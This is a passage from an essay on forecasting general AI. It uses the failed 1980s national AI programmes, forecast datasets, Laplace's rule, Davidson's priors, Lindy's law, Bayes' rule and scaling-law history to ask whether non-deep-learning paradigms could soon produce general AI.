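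Muehlhauser is therefore mostly right, though his conclusion fits Japan less well than the others. None of the five programmes made a dated forecast of general AI that an outsider could have scored. They are better examples of well-funded attempts to get broad abilities from hand-written knowledge, though Alvey and ESPRIT are marginal examples because they spent most of their money on other things.

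The programmes missed targets much easier than general AI, such as playing Go at amateur grade 1, which counts against their methods. But the programmes are little help in estimating how often people who announce general AI are wrong, because hardly anyone in the 1980s announced it.

In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that by 1978 machines would be redesigning themselves and transforming science. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected AI at an adult human level within 20 years and another 32% within 50. Both groups were wrong. The remaining 42% expected it to take longer and may still be right.

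### Who gets into a collection of forecasts

A larger sample of forecasts would help if it were a fair one. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 95 dated forecasts of human-level AI. About a third of the forecasts they classed as expert predicted it would arrive in 16 to 25 years. The non-expert forecasts followed almost the same pattern, as did 15 forecasts that had already failed. They saw no sign that expertise helped, and thought this unsurprising because people learn to predict well from quick feedback, which AI forecasters rarely get.

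Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the comparison with non-experts was a mistake because Armstrong and Sotala had misread a spreadsheet column. The column recorded how each person had arrived at a date, not whether that person was an expert, and some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post of the same title. When Armstrong sorted the forecasts again, 54% of those by researchers working specifically on general AI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers.

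The resemblance to failed forecasts is also weaker evidence than it seems. A forecast made in 1970 for 2070 could not have failed by 2012, so the forecasts that had failed by then were bound to be short-term, whatever their quality.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, cleaned up the same collection and cut it to 65 entries. In its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the median date given since 2000 was 2033 among general-AI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers, though one group had only 13 people and the other 16. Public statements gave dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) suggests this is because optimists are more likely to become experts and early dates are more likely to get published.

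Muehlhauser adds that about 70% of the 65 forecasts came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The organisation that commissioned the collection had close ties to the futurists. People searching in other circles might have found quite different forecasts.

These biases especially affect claims about new paradigms, because the person who announces one has usually chosen to work on it. Even without examining the method, we can say that a founder is likely to give an earlier date for general AI than most AI researchers would.

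### Laplace's rule

The simplest way to turn a run of failures into a probability comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose that every attempt has the same unknown chance *p* of success, and that all values of *p* from 0 to 1 seem equally likely at the start. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

P = ∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 / (n + 2)

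where both integrals run from 0 to 1. The factor (1 − p)ⁿ is the probability of *n* failures in a row, so each new failure shifts weight towards small values of *p*. An easier way to remember the rule is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and then work out the share of successes.

If the five programmes count separately, the next one has a 1/7 chance of producing general AI, or about 14%. If they count as a single attempt, because they imitated one another, the chance is 1/3, or about 33%.

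Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, complain that people who argue from past cases rarely justify grouping them together. They propose testing such arguments by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and checking whether the argument still works. If MITI had rejected the Fifth Generation plan, Britain would probably not have paid for the Alvey Programme's AI work, and DARPA would have had a weaker case in Congress. There might then have been two or three failures instead of five, and Laplace's rule would give a chance of success of 1/4 or 1/5. But symbolic AI would have been just as good or bad a route to general AI, so it seems wrong to count five separate failures.

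Statisticians have a similar problem when they survey several people from the same household, whose answers tend to agree. They can estimate how many independent answers *n* related ones are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here *r* measures how closely the cases resemble one another, from 0 for independent cases to 1 for exact copies. If *r* is 0.5, which is only a guess, the five programmes count as about 1.7 independent ones, and Laplace's rule gives 27%.

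All these answers are far too high. Few people in 1993 would have given the next national AI programme even a one-in-seven chance of producing general AI. The rule produces such high estimates because it starts by giving the first attempt a 50% chance of success. Discounting the failures because the programmes copied one another moves the estimate back towards 50%, so weaker evidence makes the next attempt look more promising.

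### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, worked out a better version of this method. He defined general AI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He first applied Laplace's rule to calendar years. AI research began in 1956, so by 2020 there had been 64 years of failure, and the chance of success in the next year was 1/66. The chance of success by the end of 2036 was

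1 − (65/66 × 66/67 × … × 81/82) = 1 − 65/82 ≈ 20%

The same rule would have given someone in 1956 a 91% chance of success within ten years. Counting in months instead of years would have raised that to 99%, even though the research was the same. The 1980s programmes raise the same problem with units, since Strategic Computing could count as one failure, as ten yearly failures, or as three failures, one for each of its military applications.

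Davidson's solution is to choose the starting probability with some care. His method needs a date when serious work began, a definition of a trial, the chance 1/N that the first trial succeeds, and a number *v* that controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. After *n* failures, the chance for the next trial is

1 / (N + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the special case in which N is 2 and *v* is 1.

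To choose N, Davidson looked at several reference classes. One contained 11 ambitious technologies and advances that scientific fields had achieved, which took a median of 75 years. He stressed that all this evidence was weak, and settled on a first-year chance of about 1/300. With *v* set to 1, 64 failures reduce this to 1/364, and the chance of general AI by the end of 2036 is about 4%. It rises to 15% if the trials are increases in computing power, because he expected computing to grow quickly. He combined several versions into an overall estimate of 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

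In this calculation, 64 years of failure lowered the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. The starting probability matters much more, as it does for the 1980s programmes. Suppose a forecaster gives a large new programme a 1 in 20 chance of reaching general AI before considering the record. With *v* set to 1, five separate failures reduce this to 1/25, or 4%, while a single failure reduces it to 1/21, or 4.8%. Whether the programmes copied one another, and so count as one failure rather than five, makes a large difference under Laplace's rule but hardly any here. The record should move a sensible starting estimate by only about one percentage point.

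Davidson's 8% covers general AI by any method. He left out evidence about how close AI systems already were to general AI because he wanted a baseline that people could adjust. That was reasonable in 2021, but AI has advanced so much since then that the baseline alone is now a poor forecast.

### Lindy's law

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which takes money and hard work, from insight. Managers can often estimate how long grind will take, but nobody can plan when an insight will come. They pointed out that mathematicians seldom try to predict when somebody will solve a major problem such as the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. ICOT's faster inference machines were largely grind and arrived roughly on time, whereas a new paradigm usually takes insight.

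*Lindy's law* is a rule of thumb for such cases. It says that something that has lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. Suppose the current paradigm is *T* years old and will last *D* years in all. If there is nothing special about the present, today is equally likely to fall anywhere in that period, so T/D is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. A new paradigm arrives within *t* years if D is no more than T + t, which means that T/D is at least T/(T + t). The probability is therefore

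1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t)

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander illustrates the idea with a geyser. If the geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, the formula gives an 86% chance of an eruption in the next hour. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, the chance is about one in 880 million.

Alexander applied the law to AI paradigms in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He dated the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to 2017, and modern deep learning to 2010. The last row of this table extends his method to neural networks as a whole. He dates those to the 1950s, and the row uses 1956 as the starting year.

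| An advance as big as | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years |
| Deep learning | 16 years | about 5 years | 16 years |
| Neural networks | 70 years | about 23 years | 70 years |

Alexander argued that general AI could be close even if it needs a new paradigm. The paradigm could arrive within a few years, and companies could develop it quickly because they already have enormous amounts of computing power. This argument is good if the paradigm only has to be as new as the transformer, but weaker if it has to replace neural networks altogether. The formula gives only a 4% chance of that within three years (3/73), and existing chips might not suit the new method.

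The formula's only input is age, so the result cannot show whether the next paradigm will be symbolic or transparent. It could be another kind of neural network that is even harder to understand, as Steven Byrnes expects. Someone forecasting transparent general AI needs several more probabilities. Suppose there is a 25% chance of a new paradigm within three years, a 20% chance that it is mainly symbolic, a 50% chance that people can then predict its behaviour, and a 30% chance that it soon leads to general AI. If each figure assumes that the earlier conditions hold, the chance of all four is 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3, or less than 1%. More generous guesses of 50%, 80% and 60% for the last three raise it to only 6%.

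The law has more than one version. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien technology might last, assumes that the *average* remaining life is proportional to the present age, *T*. If the two are equal, the chance of a new paradigm within *t* years is 1 − (T/(T + t))². For the transformer this gives 44% within three years. Alexander's formula gives 25% because it sets the *median* remaining life equal to the present age, although both versions could be summed up as "it will last about as long again".

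Readers of Astral Codex Ten raised other objections. One complained that Alexander was doing statistics with a single data point. Another noticed that the predicted end date moves later as time passes. Someone who applied the law in 2033 would expect transformers to last another 16 years, even if a new paradigm replaced them in 2034. A third reader defended this by comparing it to waiting for a rare item in a video game. If players don't know how rare the item is, the longer they have waited, the longer they should expect to keep waiting. But people who have waited 17 minutes for a bus that they know comes every 20 minutes should expect it soon.

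AI forecasters have no timetable, but they know a lot about research budgets, test results and the methods people are trying. Alexander recommends Lindy's law only for "conditions of true ignorance", so it works best as a check on more detailed forecasts.

One reader also argued that the gaps between advances are shrinking. In Alexander's list, 43 years separate the multi-layer network of 1967 from modern deep learning, and the next three gaps are 7, 5 and 2 years. Some of this is probably an illusion, because people remember minor advances from 2022 more easily than those from 1985.

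### Bayes' rule

Laplace's rule and Lindy's law take no account of what a particular company or laboratory has achieved. Bayes' rule can include it:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

1. Before hearing any details, someone gives a hybrid method a 5% chance of leading to general AI within ten years. The odds are 1 to 19.
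2. The method's founder makes a confident announcement and raises a lot of money. Suppose this happens with 90% of the methods that would succeed and 60% of those that would not. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. The odds become 1.5 to 19, and the probability rises to about 7%.
3. Suppose that, instead of the announcement, the method produces a result that half of the successful methods would have produced by this stage, but only 5% of the unsuccessful ones. The ratio is 0.5/0.05, or 10. The odds become 10 to 19, and the probability rises to about 34%.

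The 1980s record is most useful in the second step. It shows that methods that fall well short of general AI can easily attract confidence and public money, so the 60% should not be replaced with a very small number. We can't estimate the 90% from history, because no method has clearly reached general AI yet. But the specialists who studied neural networks for DARPA in 1988 expected them to find only a niche. Methods that do well later do not always have the most confident supporters early on, which is a reason to keep the ratio close to 1.

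Copying makes the programmes' failures weaker evidence against symbolic AI, but it also made the earlier enthusiasm weaker evidence in its favour. An observer in 1985 who started at 5% and treated the Japanese, American, British and European programmes as four independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would have used Bayes' rule to multiply the odds by 1.5⁴, or about 5, and reached 21%. If the later programmes had simply followed Japan's, the right answer would have been about 7%.

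The starting probability still matters a great deal.

| Starting probability | After a confident, funded claim (ratio 1.5) | After a strong result (ratio 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 9% |
| 5% | 7% | 34% |
| 20% | 27% | 71% |

Two people can therefore agree on how strong the evidence from a result is and still disagree about whether that approach is likely to lead to general AI. But a strong result should change both their estimates much more than an announcement does.

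### Computing power and AI researchers

A forecaster who uses the 1980s programmes in any of these calculations assumes that the next attempt will resemble them. Computing power is one reason to doubt this. Training AlexNet on the equipment available in 1988 would have taken centuries, so anyone who counted neural networks' early disappointments as failures of the method would have been misled. Hybrids that learn, such as Ndea's, could benefit from modern computers in the same way. The argument is weaker for hand-written knowledge, since ICOT and Cyc both got much faster machines without coming close to general AI. The old failures should therefore count more heavily against a plan that relies on hand-written rules than against one where the system learns its own.

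AI systems now do some of the work of AI research, and Alexander expects this to bring new paradigms sooner than Lindy's law predicts. Davidson's method can allow for this by measuring trials in person-years of research instead of calendar years. ICOT had at most about 100 researchers for eleven years, or 1,100 person-years. AI agents that could do the work of 1,000 researchers could match that effort in just over a year. They might also write and check rules far more cheaply than Cyc's staff could, which would ease the problem that held symbolic systems back most.

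However, deep learning benefits from the same help. The leading companies use their AI agents mainly to improve the neural networks they already sell, and Alexander doubts that they will risk much on a new paradigm while larger models keep getting better. Research by AI agents is therefore a good reason to expect general AI sooner, but a much weaker reason to expect a transparent method to achieve it first.

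## Which early signs separated successful paradigms from failed ones

Under Bayes' rule, a strong result should change a forecast far more than a confident announcement does, but forecasters have to recognise a strong result before the outcome is known. An outsider could have checked the following six signs at the time.

1. Results improve steadily as researchers add computing power or data.
2. New tasks need little new handwork, such as writing rules or labelling examples.
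3. The method wins on tests that other people set.
4. It runs on commodity hardware.
5. Outsiders adopt it without a subsidy.
6. Its developers fix milestones beforehand and report the ones they miss.

A fair trial of these signs has to ignore everything that happened after the date of each case.

### Symbolic systems, 1986 to 1990

ICOT presented its halfway results in Tokyo in late 1988. The Office of Naval Research's *Scientific Information Bulletin* (1989) printed reports by five computer scientists who attended. Joseph Goguen of Oxford found the work on machine design ordinary and behind schedule. The main exhibit, a 64-processor machine with a new operating system, had been running for two weeks and handled only simple programs, so ICOT had no full performance figures. Goguen thought it was still unclear how far logic programming could exploit parallel hardware.

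Jane Liu of the University of Illinois complained that ICOT's speakers described their achievements but not their mistakes, and often did not compare their results with other people's. She had also heard that large companies with strong laboratories, such as NEC, were unenthusiastic. Yet she was convinced that ICOT would reach 100 million inferences a second, and it did. Herbert Simon, the keynote speaker, argued that hardware had not been the bottleneck, and that Prolog machines were not necessarily good value compared with powerful general-purpose ones. An attentive visitor could therefore have seen, four years before the project ended, that the speed target was safe but the hopes for intelligence were doubtful.

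The project does slightly better on milestones, because JIPDEC had published halfway targets in 1981. But according to *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, ICOT made the detailed plan for each stage only at the end of the previous one, so it could set later milestones to fit the results it already had.

Strategic Computing appeared to be doing better in 1987. Roland and Shiman's history of the DARPA programme reports that the vocabulary of Carnegie Mellon's speech recogniser grew from 250 words in January 1986 to 1,000 the following year. The Navy's FRESH system did in 90 minutes a job that took staff 15 hours. But the speech recogniser relied on statistics from recordings, so its progress is little evidence for the value of hand-written rules. By 1986 DARPA's managers could already see that knowledge-based systems were hard to transfer to new settings. Jack Schwartz, the computing office's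 new head, compared the effort to rowing to the moon and thought the AI algorithms of the day did not scale.

DARPA had set dated targets, which made progress easier to check. The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) lists targets of up to 10 km/h on roads from 1985 and up to 5 km/h off-road from 1987. The land vehicle managed about 3 km/h in each case, though whether it missed the targets is debatable because they were worded as "up to".

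XCON, which configured Digital's computers, had the best record of any expert system. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, reported that it configured more than 97% of orders for one family of machines. Digital used XCON because it saved money. The company had rewritten the system's rule language to run fast enough for daily work on Digital's general-purpose computers. Schlumberger had built an expert system for oil exploration, and Xerox was testing one for designing copiers.

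The same article contained a warning about writing rules by hand. The first usable version had taken less than one person-year. Digital and its partners then spent over 50 person-years taking the system from about 700 rules to about 3,500, or roughly 56 new rules per person-year. That effort included other work, such as making the program faster, so the comparison exaggerates the slowdown. But about 35% of some 2,500 added rules, or 875, went on handling new types of computer from the same company, which was more than the roughly 750 rules in the whole original program. An observer in 1986 could not have used the finding that half the rules changed every year, because Soloway and colleagues first published it in 1987.

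Cyc had about half a million entries in 1988, and its builders expected 2 million in 1989. That was a clear milestone, but it measured how much people had entered rather than what Cyc could do with it. In 1990 nobody outside the project had a test that Cyc could pass or fail. MCC's member companies funded Cyc without needing a government programme, but they were paying for research rather than a working product. Even Simon, who was sceptical about inference machines, cited Cyc in Tokyo as good experimental work.

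### Neural networks in 1990 and 2012

In 1990 an observer had little reason to prefer neural networks. ALVINN, a network that steered a van, had saved months of programming, but it needed a special machine for training and drove no better than a conventional program. Few networks were in commercial use. Nobody had shown that results would keep improving with larger networks, and the forecasts with dates in DARPA's 1988 study covered hardware speed, not what networks would be able to do.

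By the end of 2012 the evidence for deep learning was much better. AlexNet, trained on mass-market graphics cards, had easily won a contest run by other researchers, and its builders had found that larger networks did better. Microsoft's researchers had already used deep networks in speech recognition. Handwork remained a weakness, because people usually had to label new examples for each new task.

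### GPT-3 and the scaling laws

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) expressed the first sign as a formula and followed some trends over more than seven orders of magnitude. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) credits Hestness and colleagues with having already reported in 2017 that deep learning often improves predictably with size, data and computing.

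They trained language models of up to 1.5 billion weights to predict the next token of web text, and measured the *loss*. For one token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave it a chance of one in ten, the loss is ln 10, or 2.30. With enough data, the average loss L of a model with N weights was close to

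L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Doubling the number of weights multiplied the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A network with 6 wide layers had a loss within 3% of one with 48 narrower layers, so researchers did not have to find a new design for each size.

The formula also forecasts the loss of much larger models. It gives a loss of 2.30 for 1.5 billion weights, as in the example, and 1.60 for 175 billion, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about one in five. Kaplan's team published in January 2020 and expected larger models to perform better. That May, OpenAI described GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights.

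*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) lists eight versions, from 125 million weights to 175 billion, each trained on 300 billion tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so the largest needed

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.2 × 10²³

operations, nearly 700,000 times as many as AlexNet.

A lower loss does not prove that a model is useful, so the results on other tasks mattered more. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) shows that GPT-3's average accuracy on 42 benchmarks rose with model size, and rose faster when the prompt contained a few worked examples. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, calls this use of examples *in-context learning*. Someone who wants a translation can put a few translated sentences in the prompt, followed by a new one, without retraining the model or writing a rule. XCON's engineers, by contrast, had needed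 hundreds of rules to cover another range of computers.

GPT-3 beat specially trained models on some tasks, but not on SuperGLUE or SQuAD2, two well-known tests of language understanding. Progress also took a lot of computing. Kaplan's team found that loss was proportional to computing raised to the power −0.05 when they divided the computing well between model size and training. At that rate, halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computing. They saw no sign of the trend bending, but pointed out that it had to flatten before the loss reached zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still treats scaling laws as local descriptions of experiments, not universal theorems.

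Experts disagreed about how much could be concluded from GPT-3's results. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports a discussion in which several participants expected the scaling trends to continue in much larger models. One compared the work to big particle accelerator experiments because it needed so many kinds of specialist. The comparison suggests a limit to treating widely available hardware as an early sign of success, since GPT-3 ran on graphics chips that anyone could buy, but few organisations could afford enough of them.

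### The seven cases compared

In this table, "no" includes cases where nobody had yet shown the sign. A question mark means it was too early to tell or the evidence is missing.

| Case | Gains from computing or data | Little new handwork | Wins others' tests | Commodity hardware | Unsubsidised adoption | Milestones and misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCON, 1986 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
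| Strategic Computing, 1987 | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Fifth Generation, 1988 | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Cyc, 1990 | No | No | No | ? | Partly | Partly |
| Neural networks, 1990 | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| AlexNet, 2012 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | ? | Partly |

Many of these marks are debatable. XCON gets "yes" for tests because Digital's real orders were a demanding but narrow trial, and "partly" for milestones because Digital logged errors and assigned someone to fix each kind. GPT-3 gets "partly" for milestones because the scaling laws predicted its loss but not which tasks it could do.

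If "yes" counts as one point and "partly" as half, AlexNet and GPT-3 score 4 each, XCON scores 3.5, and the neural networks of 1990 score 1.5. A forecaster who relied on these totals would have put XCON almost level with AlexNet and ranked the neural networks of 1990 below Strategic Computing.

XCON scores well because winning tests, running on ordinary machines and attracting paying users show that a method is useful now, not that it will spread to other kinds of work. Bobrow's team wrote in 1986 that an expert system often succeeded because of its narrow focus.

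The mistake about neural networks is harder to correct. They needed far more computing power and data than anyone had in 1990, and no result available then could show how they would perform with that much. Hyperon's supporters could fairly say the same of their system today, but so could supporters of every method that never worked, and the table can't be used to tell in advance which methods will work.

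Having fixed milestones did not distinguish successful paradigms from failed ones. Strategic Computing had dated targets, whereas AlexNet's builders succeeded without any. Milestones still help forecasters recognise failure, but they are weak evidence that a method will succeed.

### How much of this is hindsight

Anyone who lists early signs in 2026 already knows that deep learning improved with scale and ran on graphics cards, so the signs they choose will fit the outcome too well. The last three rows of the table also show the same paradigm at three dates, so the table contains only one success.

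A sign can look impressive by luck alone. If each of the seven marks were a coin toss between "yes" and "no", a given sign would have a 1 in 128 chance of getting "yes" for the three neural rows and "no" for the other four. Someone who considered 50 signs without saying so would have about a one-in-three chance of finding at least one that fit this pattern.

A partial check is to leave out each case in turn, keep only the signs on which every remaining neural case did better than every remaining rival, and judge the omitted case by those signs.

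- Without XCON, the handwork and hardware signs survive, if Cyc's unknown mark for hardware is ignored. Hardware then wrongly picks XCON as a winner.
- Without the neural networks of 1990, the handwork sign and the sign about computing and data survive. They disagree about the missing case, and only handwork gets it right.
- Without any one of the other five, only handwork survives, and it gets the missing case right each time.

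Little new handwork is therefore the most robust of the six signs, followed by gains from computing or data. But the handwork result depends on rating ALVINN "partly". Its builders had to write a program to draw artificial roads, and a stricter judge could count that as a lot of handwork and rate it "no". No sign would then separate all seven cases. Leaving out all three neural rows would leave no successes in the comparison.

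### Scoring the present claims

Most of the evidence that would settle these signs for today's projects is missing.

| Project | In its favour | Against it | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERSES's AXIOM | Learned simple games from the screen, with few built-in assumptions | Tested on games its own researchers designed; no buyer; no date for general AI | Gains from more computing; hardware |
| Hyperon | Nothing clear yet | Goertzel's dates cover general AI by any route, so they are not milestones for Hyperon | The other five signs |
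| Ndea | Nothing clear yet | Nothing clear yet | All six signs |
| Tong Tong | Nothing clear yet | BIGAI made the comparison with a young child itself | The other five signs |
| DARPA's ANSR | Nothing clear yet | Depends on public money | The other five signs |
| Safeguarded AI | ARIA announced and explained its change of course | Depends on public money | The other four signs |
| Language models with Lean | Gains from computing; solved problems that others had posed; commercial chips; paying users | People must still check that each theorem says what they mean | Handwork outside mathematics; milestones |

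Most of the marks in the strongest row are due to neural networks. The unknowns in the other rows are not failures, and developers could resolve the most important one fairly cheaply by running their method with 1, 10 and 100 times as much computing, on a test that someone else chose, and publishing all three scores.

### Results to look for by the end of 2028

The boldest claim is that general AI is near and will not be built on deep learning. This claim would become more credible if a system without a large neural network matched the best language models of 2026 on a broad set of tests chosen by outsiders. It would become less credible if, by 2028, no such system could match even GPT-3, released in 2020, on the 42 benchmarks that OpenAI used. A success would support the promise of transparency only if inspectors could also predict the system's behaviour better than they can predict a neural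 network's.

The best way to test the claim that hybrids will soon produce general AI is to compare a hybrid with the same neural network without its symbolic parts, using equal computing for both. The tasks should be ones that nobody can specify exactly, such as the research work on which Epoch AI tested models in November 2026. If the hybrid's lead grows as both systems get larger, confidence in the claim should rise. If the lead disappears, the symbolic parts were probably making up for a weakness that scale removes.

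The modest claim that symbolic parts make deep learning safer or more reliable needs a test outside mathematics. It would gain support if a firewall with a machine-checked proof survived a year of attacks by paid outsiders while a conventional firewall facing the same attackers did not. Confidence in the claim should fall if auditors randomly sample 200 AI-written requirements from systems that passed a proof checker and find that 20 or more do not match what the users meant.
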